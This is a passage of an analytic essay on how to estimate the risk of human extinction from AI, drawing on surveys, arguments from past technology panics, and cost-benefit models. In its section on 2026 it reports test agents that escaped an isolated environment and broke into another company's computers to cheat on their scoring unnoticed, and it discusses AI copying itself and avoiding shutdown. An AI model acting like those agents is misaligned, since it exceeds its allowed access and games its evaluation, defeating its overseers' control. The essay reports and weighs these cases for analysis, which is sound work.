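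Other samples are plainly unrepresentative. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a public event at Harvard University gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before the speakers began. The paper attributes much of the gap between this figure and AI researchers' estimates to the audience having chosen to come, though the organisers had also altered the question. In September 2026 the non-profit group Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, several of whom spoke of extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, notes that Palisade found them through its own contacts and that it admits including too many members of safety teams. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which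 only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern, but, as with voters, a low ranking does not show that they think it unlikely.

Small changes of wording can also shift the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave some respondents the general question and others a narrower one, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 5 per cent to the general question and 10 per cent to the narrower one, although the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. In the 2024 round, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys,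 and adds that the surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

Nobody has a record of accuracy at predicting human extinction, and accuracy on nearer questions has been little help in deciding whose estimate to adopt. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. When the institute checked the questions settled by 2025, it found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on them and the size of their long-run estimates. Experts also disagree about less extreme outcomes. In the panel's 2025 survey, a quarter of them thought it at least 81 per cent likely that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics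 by 2040, and another quarter thought it at most 30 per cent likely.

Agreement among many people may be very weak evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports putting the survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their answers clustered around 10 per cent and varied much less than those of human researchers. The models had learned from much the same human writing, so their agreement probably reflects a figure that people often repeat. Agreement among human experts who read the same books and talk to the same colleagues has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

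The choice of respondents can determine the estimate. A campaigner who polls people already working to prevent catastrophe will get a high figure, and a company that polls its investors will probably get a low one. Presenting either figure as a neutral measure of the threat begs the question, because the respondents' views of the threat affected who was polled. When Geoffrey Hinton defended Hubinger's figure on *Newsnight*, he added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. That admission limits how much weight his endorsement should carry.

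The surveys can at least show whether people who work in AI worry about extinction. About three-quarters of the respondents in 2024 gave at least a 1 per cent chance to extinction or something comparable. AI Impacts says that people used to claim that nobody in the field worried about it, which would have been a good reason for everyone else to relax, but these answers contradict that claim. To find out whether the worried researchers are right, one has to look at their arguments.

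### Physical limits and checkpoints

Critics of the fear have at least one argument that does not depend on anyone's temperament, which is that people would have chances to stop a dangerous machine before it came into being or did much harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* collects three versions. The psychologist Steven Pinker says that the way to deal with an all-powerful malevolent computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and his co-writers argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, and so would have reason to keep them alive until the whole economy ran without human labour. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice a machine trying to exterminate them and turn it off. He has since said that AI could threaten humanity's existence, mainly through deliberate misuse.

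The paper puts these together as a single argument. A threatening superintelligence would have to get through several checkpoints:

- People build it.
- People give up control of the resources it needs.
- The economy becomes fully automated.
- The machine gains access to weapons of mass destruction.
- People fail to shut it down.

At each checkpoint people could intervene, so they are able to prevent the catastrophe.

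Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that people could prevent a catastrophe. To conclude that the danger is small, a critic must add that they probably would, and must say whether the checkpoints would fail separately or together. Suppose that each of the five has a 30 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. Suppose instead that there is a 20 per cent chance of a desperate race between companies or countries, in which each checkpoint has a 90 per cent chance of failing, and that otherwise each has a 15 per cent chance. Each checkpoint still has a 30 per cent chance of failing overall, but the chance that all five fail is about 12 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that two people could agree on how likely each checkpoint is to fail and still differ about fiftyfold in their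 estimates of the danger.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* argues that the later checkpoints may not work, because a machine far better than people at nearly everything could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. If the machine can by definition outwit everyone, it follows that people can't stop it. A critic can accept that and still ask whether any real system would have such abilities, or whether weaker ones would appear first and give people time to notice.

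The paper argues that the decision whether to build the machine is a better place to stop. But people would have to recognise a dangerous system before they finished it, and new models have shown abilities that nobody predicted. Rivals would also have to cooperate. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and none did. More recent events give the checkpoint argument more support. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026, and in June the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. But both acted late, OpenAI after its agents had misbehaved and the government after Anthropic had released the models.

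Some critics point to physical obstacles. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also trained as a microbiologist, argues that a design is not enough to make a lethal virus. The sequence of steps, the temperature and the surroundings must all be right, and the process fails if any one of them is wrong. Otherwise, he adds, drug design would be very easy. His argument is a good reason to expect any one attempt to fail, but it is weaker against a machine that could make many attempts, or could persuade skilled people to do the work without knowing its purpose, as Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests in the same article. It also covers only biological weapons, though these are among the dangers that people worried about AI mention most.

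In the same article Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, complains that predictions of doom give too little detail for anyone to prove or disprove them. The criticism is fair when someone offers only a percentage and a date. But it doesn't show that the danger is small, because a confident prediction that nothing will go wrong is just as hard to check in advance. Either side can answer her by naming an earlier event that would show its prediction is wrong.

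### Capability growth and the incidents of 2026

A worried person also needs reasons for concern that don't depend on already being worried. One is that AI has repeatedly improved faster than experts expected. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. It reported in 2025 that the length of task a leading model could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and its later measurements show faster growth. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have repeatedly moved up the year in which they give machines an even chance of doing every task better than people, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 one.

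This growth undermines low estimates based on the belief that machines can't carry out long plans. It doesn't show that machines will have harmful aims, and it mostly concerns work on computers, where Xing's obstacles don't arise. People who already expected very capable AI but thought it would be easy to control, as some sceptics in the 2024 study seem to have done, have little reason to change their estimates.

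The incidents of 2026 bear more directly on control. That summer, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Investigators concluded that hundreds of the agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the researchers running the test did not know about the break-in while it was happening. Several other developers disclosed similar cases that summer.

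Schmidt asked whether people would notice. The people in charge did not notice in time to prevent the break-in, so the incident is evidence against relying on them to do so. It also matches a step in the argument for concern, that a system may do forbidden things to reach an ordinary goal, in this case a good test score. But nobody died, and the company found out and stopped the agents. The incident shows that agents can cross a boundary their developers thought secure, though it is far from showing that they could keep control of anything against determined opposition.

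### Evidence that would move both camps

People with very different starting estimates can respond sensibly to the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose an event is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. A worried person who began at 20 per cent should then move to about 71 per cent, and a sceptic who began at 0.1 per cent should move to about 1 per cent. Both have multiplied their odds by ten, but the gap between their percentages has grown. The event would have to be about a thousand times as likely, instead of ten, to bring the sceptic to 50 per cent. So a sceptic who hardly changes their estimate after a frightening incident may still be taking it into account, as may a worried person whose estimate falls only slightly after a reassuring result.

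The participants in the 2024 study looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. The most useful one they found was an announcement by an independent evaluator such as METR that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They estimated that even learning whether this happened would close only a small part of the gap. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed some related behavior by escaping confinement and working together, but they did not avoid shutdown.

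By 2030, both camps should have learned something from the speed of progress, since optimists and pessimists on the institute's panel agreed that it affects the danger.

Developers' experience with their own systems would also be evidence. If they tighten their controls and unauthorised behaviour becomes rarer as models become more capable, worried people should lower their estimates. If it becomes more common despite serious efforts to stop it, sceptics should raise theirs. For a fair comparison, somebody other than the developers would have to count both the incidents and the tests, because a company that tests twice as much will probably find more incidents.

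The optimists' expectation that warnings will lead to protection can also be tested. The panel's median expert thinks it more likely than not that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion. Effective rules in response to such an event would support the optimists on this important premise, and a weak response would support the pessimists. Xing's argument would be much weaker if AI systems could carry out difficult laboratory work from start to finish without skilled help, and stronger if they kept failing at it while excelling at mathematics and programming.

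Forecasts with short deadlines are easier to test by waiting. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Suppose someone thinks his figure and a figure of 1 per cent are equally likely to be right. If three years pass without regulation, a coordinated slowdown or a catastrophe, her confidence in his figure should fall from 50 to about 23 per cent. If companies do coordinate a slowdown, his condition will not have been met, and the absence of a catastrophe will be much weaker evidence that he was wrong. Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50 per cent without giving a date, so waiting cannot prove him wrong.

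## Inferring the threat from earlier alarms

Some critics grant that AI has no record of catastrophes and turn to the record of earlier alarms. People have worried about new technologies since antiquity, and many of those worries now look silly. If people usually exaggerate the danger of a new technology, they are probably exaggerating the danger of AI too. This argument is the best reply to the charge of begging the question because both sides can check its premise, as they can with the argument from past inventions.

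### The lists and the people who use them

In July 2026, Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* listed nine scares from Techlashed, an interactive timeline of technology-driven moral panics that Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University built largely with AI. The first is Socrates' fear, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, that writing would weaken memory. The next four are scholars' fear that cheap printed books would corrupt morals, the "bicycle face" that cyclists of the 1890s supposedly risked, critics' claim that the telegraph would destroy leisure, and an outcry over privacy after Kodak's camera of 1888. The last four concern radio, television, video games, and the internet with social media. The columnist allows that AI could turn out differently, but calls the historical ledger "lopsided to the point of being nearly one-sided".

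The columnist at TechCentral.ie lists different alarms. In the 1940s newspapers warned that the first electronic computers might become "the monster in control". In 1986 the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler imagined self-replicating machines that would consume the biosphere, which people came to call "grey goo". In 1992 an English professor coined "Frankenfood" for genetically modified crops. The columnist predicts that in thirty years somebody will write about the Great AI Panic of the 2020s. Some academics generalise in the same way. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a preprint on psychologists' fear of technology, holds that once most people have adopted a technology, early concerns about it prove overinflated and then inaccurate.

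Maynard does not seem to draw this conclusion himself. In an article about neo-Luddites that Fortune republished, Maynard (2023) found that they shared the idea that technology can do harm if nobody develops it responsibly, and added that "maybe that approach isn't such a bad thing". The *Advanced Technology Transitions* page of his university initiative, Future of Being Human, lists an AI-built website about "moral panics", apparently Techlashed. It also lists an essay on the questions people should be asking about transformative technology "before it's too late", which suggests he does not think history has already answered them.

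The fullest scholarly account of these alarms comes from the psychologist Amy Orben. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, starts with a paediatrician, Mary Preston, who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Americans had owned 17 million radios in 1932 and owned 44 million by 1940. Researchers later asked nearly the same questions about comic books, television, video games and social media. Orben describes a cycle with four stages:

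1. A technology becomes popular, and people blame it for some change that already troubles them, such as teenage violence.
2. Politicians take up the cause and ask scientists for an answer.
3. The scientists start again from nothing, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology.
4. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves on to that.

The think tank ITIF's podcast *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020) introduces her work as a story about "generations of fear mongers". But in her paper, Orben mainly complains that research is too slow to be useful. She says the past is often too different from the future to predict what a new technology will do, and that it is "just a matter of time" before somebody invents a harmful one.

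Her history supports the critics on one point. If people ask of each new medium whether it is addictive and whether it makes children violent, the questions probably arise more from its popularity than from anything particular to it. A parent who hears that chatbots are ruining a generation's minds has good reason to ask for better evidence than Preston had. But the last stage of the cycle counts against the critics. On Orben's account, these alarms ended because new ones replaced them, not because of evidence. People stopped worrying about radio because they had begun to worry about television, so the end of that worry doesn't show that anybody had found radio harmless.

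### Nine alarms and the rule of succession

The inference from past alarms can be put into numbers. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating how likely an event is from how often it has happened so far. If it has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen next time is

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

After nine alarms and no catastrophe, this gives (0 + 1) ÷ (9 + 2), or about 9 per cent, for the tenth alarm. After 99 alarms and no catastrophe, it gives 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 per cent, for the hundredth.

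The rule assumes that every alarm has the same unknown chance, *p*, of ending in catastrophe, and that before we look at any cases, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the chance is *p*, nine alarms in a row will end safely with probability (1 − *p*)⁹. High values of *p* make that record very unlikely, so they lose most of their weight, and low values gain it. The average of *p* under the new weights is the answer:

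∫₀¹ *p*(1 − *p*)⁹ d*p* ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)⁹ d*p* = (1/110) ÷ (1/10) = 1/11.

When there are few cases, the answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. Statisticians often use one that gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent after nine safe outcomes. Someone who began by thinking that one technology in a thousand is catastrophic, as though she had already seen 998 safe ones, would end at 1 in 1,009, so the nine cases would barely change her estimate. With no cases at all, Laplace's rule gives any event a 50 per cent chance, which is as absurd as saying that the odds are even because nobody knows. Nine safe outcomes don't rule out a high risk either. If one alarm in five ended in catastrophe, nine in a row would still end safely about 13 per cent of the time.

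Neither 9 per cent nor 1 per cent shows that concern about AI is excessive. The 9 per cent figure is close to the 10 per cent that the median researcher gave in the latest AI Impacts survey, so a critic who relies on Dossier's nine cases ends up with roughly the estimate he wanted to call a panic. If the catastrophe is extinction, even a 1 per cent chance means an expected loss of about 80 million lives in a world of eight billion people. Whether that justifies a given response depends on what the response costs and how much good it does.

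A worried person can't use the 9 per cent either, because it depends on the length of the list. A columnist who had stopped after three examples would have got 20 per cent, even though nothing in the world would be different.

### Whether the cases are alike

Laplace's rule works well for drawing balls from one urn, but bicycles and advanced AI are not obviously in the same urn, and the alarms about them were of different kinds. Nobody in the 1890s thought cycling would cause human extinction. People feared for memory, morals, leisure, privacy and family life, so humanity's survival doesn't show whether they were right. A fair test of catastrophe forecasts would need a sample of such forecasts.

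TechCentral.ie's list comes closer, but it includes Alan Turing, who said in a BBC radio talk that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The columnist answers that we are still here. But Turing was forecasting what would happen once machines could think, and people who worry about superintelligence are making the same forecast now. Counting it as a false alarm assumes that it won't come true, which is the point in dispute.

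Grey goo is a better case because it was a fear of extinction and people examined it. The Royal Society concluded that it was too far in the future for regulators to worry about, and Drexler wished he had never coined the term. Those who dismissed it had looked at what nanotechnology could do rather than relying on how earlier scares had turned out.

Some of the people building AI are also raising the alarm about it, which both TechCentral.ie's columnist and Picardo (2026), in *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic*, call unusual. Picardo, who advises schools, compares AI with earlier scares but concedes that "we don't yet know the true size of the harm". Few earlier alarms came from inside a field. One came in 1974, when biologists halted some experiments in genetic engineering. According to *Historical Examples of Opposition to Technological Progress*, an online collection, scientists, lawyers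 and officials debated the risks for three days at the Asilomar conference in 1975 and let the work go on under guidelines. The American authorities relaxed their rules within a few years and no disaster followed, so the danger from ordinary experiments was probably small. But that is only one case, or two with Drexler. After two safe outcomes, Laplace's rule gives a 25 per cent chance that the next such alarm will prove justified, but two cases are too few to make that estimate reliable.

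We can use the record of earlier alarms to judge how much a new one is worth as evidence. Suppose someone thinks that 5 per cent of new technologies are seriously dangerous. If people raise the alarm about every new technology, hearing one gives her no evidence, and she should stay at 5 per cent. If they raise it about all the dangerous ones and half of the safe ones, she should move to about 9.5 per cent. In neither case should she go below 5 per cent. Dossier's columnist writes that a panic does not signal that something has gone terribly wrong, and Orben's history gives some support to that. By the same reasoning, a panic doesn't signal that all is well. Anyone who accepts that alarms are worthless as evidence should look at the technology itself.

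### How an alarm gets onto the list

A list of moral panics contains, by definition, only alarms that somebody has already judged to be exaggerated, so it will include no real dangers however long it grows. A compiler who found 998 examples could bring Laplace's figure down to 0.1 per cent just by collecting more of them. A critic who adds AI to the list, then points out that everything on it was harmless, is using the circular reasoning described earlier. Picardo partly avoids this by including a section on alarms that proved justified.

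Alarms that proved right are easy to find. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898. Doctors objected to lead in petrol in the 1920s, but drivers went on burning it for half a century or more. In 1974 two chemists correctly warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. All three products were in mass use, so they are also counterexamples to the claim in *Avoiding Irrelevance*, at least if it covers every kind of technology. If we add them to Dossier's nine cases, Laplace's rule puts the chance that an alarm about a technology is right about serious harm at (3 + 1) ÷ (12 + 2), or about 29 per cent. This figure is no more reliable than the 9 per cent, since I could have picked one such case or thirty.

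 What one gets depends on who does the picking.

Inferring the threat from earlier alarms also requires judging how each one turned out. Dossier's columnist says that the Reformation, mass literacy and modern science followed the printing press. So did more than a century of religious wars, in which every side printed pamphlets, and a scholar who had feared disorder might not have felt refuted. The columnist also cites bank tellers, whose numbers rose for decades after the cash machine appeared, but US teller numbers have fallen sharply since about 2010. One reader replied to the column that television, video games and the internet are still destroying families. That reader may be wrong, but researchers still disagree about social media, so it is too early to count the alarm about it as false.

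Extinction causes a further difficulty, since nobody would survive to record it. If each of nine inventions had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone on a planet, people would survive on about 134 of a thousand such planets. Their historians would all write that nine alarms came to nothing, as would historians on a perfectly safe planet.

Philosophers disagree about how much the survivors can learn from their survival. Some think they can learn nothing, because they could not have observed anything else. Others think they should compare the number of survivors on safe and dangerous planets. If there were also a thousand safe planets, 1,000 of the 1,134 surviving civilisations would be on them, so a survivor could be about 88 per cent confident that her planet was safe. The record is also evidence against catastrophes that leave witnesses, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, since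 none of the nine technologies has caused one.

### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a suspected harm before anyone has proved it, often say that it leads to needless regulation. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to find out how often this had happened. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares", "over-regulation" and "false alarms", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of books by critics of regulation, and checked each one.

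Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency, explain how the team sorted them. A case counted as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67 per cent confidence, that the activity did not pose it. For each case the researchers looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national ones, and then at journal articles. Their list of cases gives these totals:

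| How they classed the case | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Real false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

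The reviewers judged that nearly a third of the scares critics had listed as groundless were real dangers. One was acid rain, which critics had described in two books as little or no threat to American forests. In 1996 a federal research programme reported that acid rain had damaged sensitive forests, especially high-elevation spruce and fir forests in the east.

The four real false alarms were the warning labels the United States required on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, American regulators' long reluctance to allow food irradiation, a 1971 decision to plant extra maize against a blight that did not return in force, and the 1976 mass vaccination against swine flu.

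Four is almost certainly too low as a count of false alarms in general. Most parents who refused the MMR vaccine were responding to a false alarm, and the review excludes the case only because no government banned the vaccine. If all eleven unregulated alarms were false, the total would be 15. If all the unsettled ones were false as well, it would be 47, or just over half. The reviewers also set a standard that few harmless things can meet. They cite the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which at that time had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

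The count of real risks may be too high. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the reviewers called risks real when nobody had demonstrated harm, for example by treating assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence about dioxin. The reviewers' list of real risks also includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe. Cox thinks such criteria could explain why they found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently. But the critics' lists would be unreliable even if their only mistakes were about the ozone layer, acid rain, and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

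Hansen and Tickner go too far in the other direction when they conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with neglected warnings. Their figure for false alarms comes from checking 88 accusations. They have no comparable figure for neglected warnings, since the agency's first volume of case studies included only warnings that people had wrongly ignored. Using that volume to estimate how often warnings are right would be Dossier's mistake in reverse.

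The swine flu case also shows that a false alarm is not necessarily an overreaction. In January 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed 40 to 50 million people, and a major epidemic had followed every previous new strain. President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because a rare neurological disease was more common among the vaccinated. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases of the disease and six deaths. Hansen and Tickner say that even with hindsight the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong, though they report signs that the consultation before it gave too little attention to dissenting opinions and alternative plans.

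### The year 2000 bug and the preparedness paradox

Swine flu did not return anywhere in the world that winter, even in the many countries that had vaccinated nobody. So vaccination can't explain its absence, and the threat was smaller than officials had feared. Other cases are harder to judge, because a successful precaution makes the danger it averted look as if it never existed. This is called the preparedness paradox, and the usual example is the year 2000 computer bug.

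Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so 2000 would look like 1900. Engineers feared that banks, power grids and pension systems would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs usually run from $300 billion to $600 billion, including about $100 billion in the United States. Very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated.

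The Y2K sceptics' best evidence comes from countries and organisations that did little to prepare. Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less than the United States or Britain and had no serious trouble. Many American schools had not finished their repairs, and over a million small American businesses had made none. On the first working day of 2000, the government agency that helps small businesses received about as many calls about computer problems as usual. Many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999, and few had reported failures.

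The Y2K fault was real. In 1992 a school in Minnesota invited a 104-year-old woman to join its kindergarten class because a computer had read her year of birth, '88, as 1988. In the mid-1990s the tills at a Michigan grocer's crashed repeatedly when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Programmers corrected many similar errors in larger systems before 2000, but they missed some. The Pentagon temporarily lost the ability to process images from several spy satellites, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

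Countries that spent little are an imperfect comparison because they benefited from work done elsewhere. Software companies sold the same corrected products everywhere, and a country that started late could copy repairs that others had tested. Small firms mostly used ordinary packaged software, which was easier to update than a bank's own programs from the 1970s. Some of these countries also relied less on computers.

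A quiet New Year in places that had made thorough repairs is almost no evidence about whether the Y2K bug was dangerous. Suppose that, with good repairs, the chance of a quiet New Year was 95 per cent if the bug was dangerous and 99 per cent if it was harmless. Quiet then multiplies the odds that the bug was harmless by only about 1.04. Without repairs, the chance of quiet might have been 30 per cent if the bug was dangerous, and quiet would multiply those odds by 3.3. These numbers are invented, but they show why the evidence from Italy, which made few repairs, matters more than the evidence from Wall Street.

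The Y2K repairs to banks and government payment systems were probably necessary, since programmers found real faults in them. Predictions of general collapse look exaggerated, and some of the spending looks excessive, such as replacing equipment that never used dates. No single verdict therefore fits the whole alarm.

People can also abuse the preparedness paradox. Anyone whose predicted disaster fails to arrive can say that the warning prevented it, and a person who always accepts this will never conclude that an alarm was exaggerated. The claim needs evidence, either from cases where people did not take the precaution, as with swine flu, or from faults that people found while taking it, as with the millennium bug.

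Both kinds of evidence could become available for AI. If no serious incident follows OpenAI's training pause of September 2026, that alone will not support either sceptics who say there was never any danger or worried people who say the pause averted it. It would be more useful to know whether companies that did not pause had incidents, and what OpenAI's engineers found wrong with their systems while training was stopped.

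## Setting the standard for a proportionate response

Even people who agree about the size of a threat need a standard of proportion to judge whether a reaction is excessive. Garland points out that sociologists of moral panic have not supplied one. Cohen came close when he wrote of stirring up "good" moral panics, but Garland thinks the word "panic" is unhelpful because it implies overreaction. He prefers Émile Durkheim's phrase "passionate outrage". He doubts that sociologists would find many examples, partly because they would rather criticise reactions than endorse them.

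Calling outrage appropriate doesn't tell a government how much to spend. Economists have had to be more definite, because officials deciding whether to rebuild a dangerous road junction need to know what a given improvement in safety is worth.

### The expected-loss rule

The expected loss from a threat is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A response that makes the harm less likely reduces the expected loss. If *C* is the cost of the response, Δ*p* the reduction in probability and *L* the loss, the response is excessive when

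*C* > Δ*p* × *L*.

Suppose a village has a 2 per cent chance of a landslide that would do $50 million of damage. A $300,000 wall that halves the chance is worth building, because it reduces the expected damage by $500,000 (1 per cent of $50 million). A $20,000 warning sign that does not reduce the expected damage is excessive, although it costs much less and the threat is the same.

Under this rule, a larger threat does not always justify a larger response, because the amount worth spending depends on how much of the threat the spending removes. A government should spend nothing on a measure that does nothing to reduce an enormous danger, but it may be right to spend a lot to remove a small one.

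### Turning the rule round

With AI, people disagree most about the probabilities. They can still use the rule if they divide the cost by the loss, which gives the reduction in risk at which a response is worth exactly what it costs:

break-even probability = *C* ÷ *L*.

The following figures illustrate the method and are not estimates. They use a value of $10 million per life, which the American government generally uses when it sets safety rules, according to Gilson (2026). This value is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not on what anyone would accept to give up their life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

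Take a research programme that costs $100 billion:

1. The loss is 340 million Americans × $10 million = $3.4 quadrillion.
2. The break-even probability is $100 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion = 0.000029.
3. So the programme is worth its cost if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points, or one chance in 34,000.

Now take a delay in AI development that costs $600 billion in lost output. Suppose that 100,000 people also die because medical advances arrive later:

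1. The deaths count as 100,000 × $10 million = $1 trillion.
2. The total cost is $1.6 trillion.
3. The break-even probability is $1.6 trillion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion = 0.00047, or about 0.047 percentage points.

The delay has to remove 16 times as much risk as the research programme. The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, argues that dramatically slowing AI improvement is the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence. If he is right, a critic who looks only at research budgets will underestimate the cost of an effective response.

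Neither calculation requires anyone to say how large the total risk is. But a measure can't remove more risk than there is, so the total determines what share of the risk the measure would have to remove:

| Total risk of extinction | Share the $100 billion programme must remove | Share the delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 29% | Impossible |

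A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can therefore support the programme and still call the delay excessive.

These figures count only American lives. Valuing all eight billion people equally would make both thresholds about 24 times lower. The method also works only for small changes in risk, since $3.4 quadrillion is about 110 years of American output and nobody could pay it.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

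A permanent ban on advanced AI would remove all of its risk, but also whatever benefits it might have brought. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how high the risk would have to be for such a ban to be worthwhile.

In Jones's simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a fixed chance of extinction each year, and society chooses how long to run it. Jones values a year of life at $250,000, about six times what an average American consumes in a year. Society should stop running AI when this ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk. With a risk of 1 per cent a year, the threshold is 10 ÷ 1 = 10. With a risk of 2 per cent, the threshold is 5, and the ratio is already about six, so society should never start.

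How soon the value rises from six to ten depends on how quickly extra money loses its usefulness as people grow richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its usefulness fast enough that welfare has a ceiling, they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

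In his other model, the risk comes all at once, and people either accept it or do without advanced AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less useful.

| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves | Consumption becomes infinite at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
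| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The middle row can be checked by hand. When γ is 2, Jones's figures make a year's welfare 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and today's level is 1. An average person's welfare is now 6, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. Jones discounts future years by 2 per cent a year, half for deaths and half for other reasons. With ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year, total welfare is then 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 325. With 10 per cent growth it is 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10), or about 342. The gamble breaks even when the chance of survival is 325 ÷ 342, which is a 4.9 per cent risk of extinction. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5 per cent, which raises total welfare with 10 per cent growth to about 458 and the break-even risk to 29 per cent.

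Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* and found that allowing for growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks. In the same calculation, if the economy would not grow without AI, the 325 falls to 300 and the highest acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 12 per cent.

Suppose someone accepts the 10 per cent figure that the median researcher gave AI Impacts, and takes γ to be 2. If AI would only make people richer, the risk is about twice what the gain is worth, so a ban isn't excessive, but it is excessive if AI would also halve the death rate. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a ban because they expect different medical benefits from AI.

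Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. He grants that many people would think extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025) later assumed that companies will develop AI and estimated how much society should pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* begins with the coronavirus pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of those at risk. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount. He then points out that if a person's life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to them, which is more than a year's output per head.

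His main case rests on these assumptions:

- AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, which comes at the end of ten years.
- No amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk.
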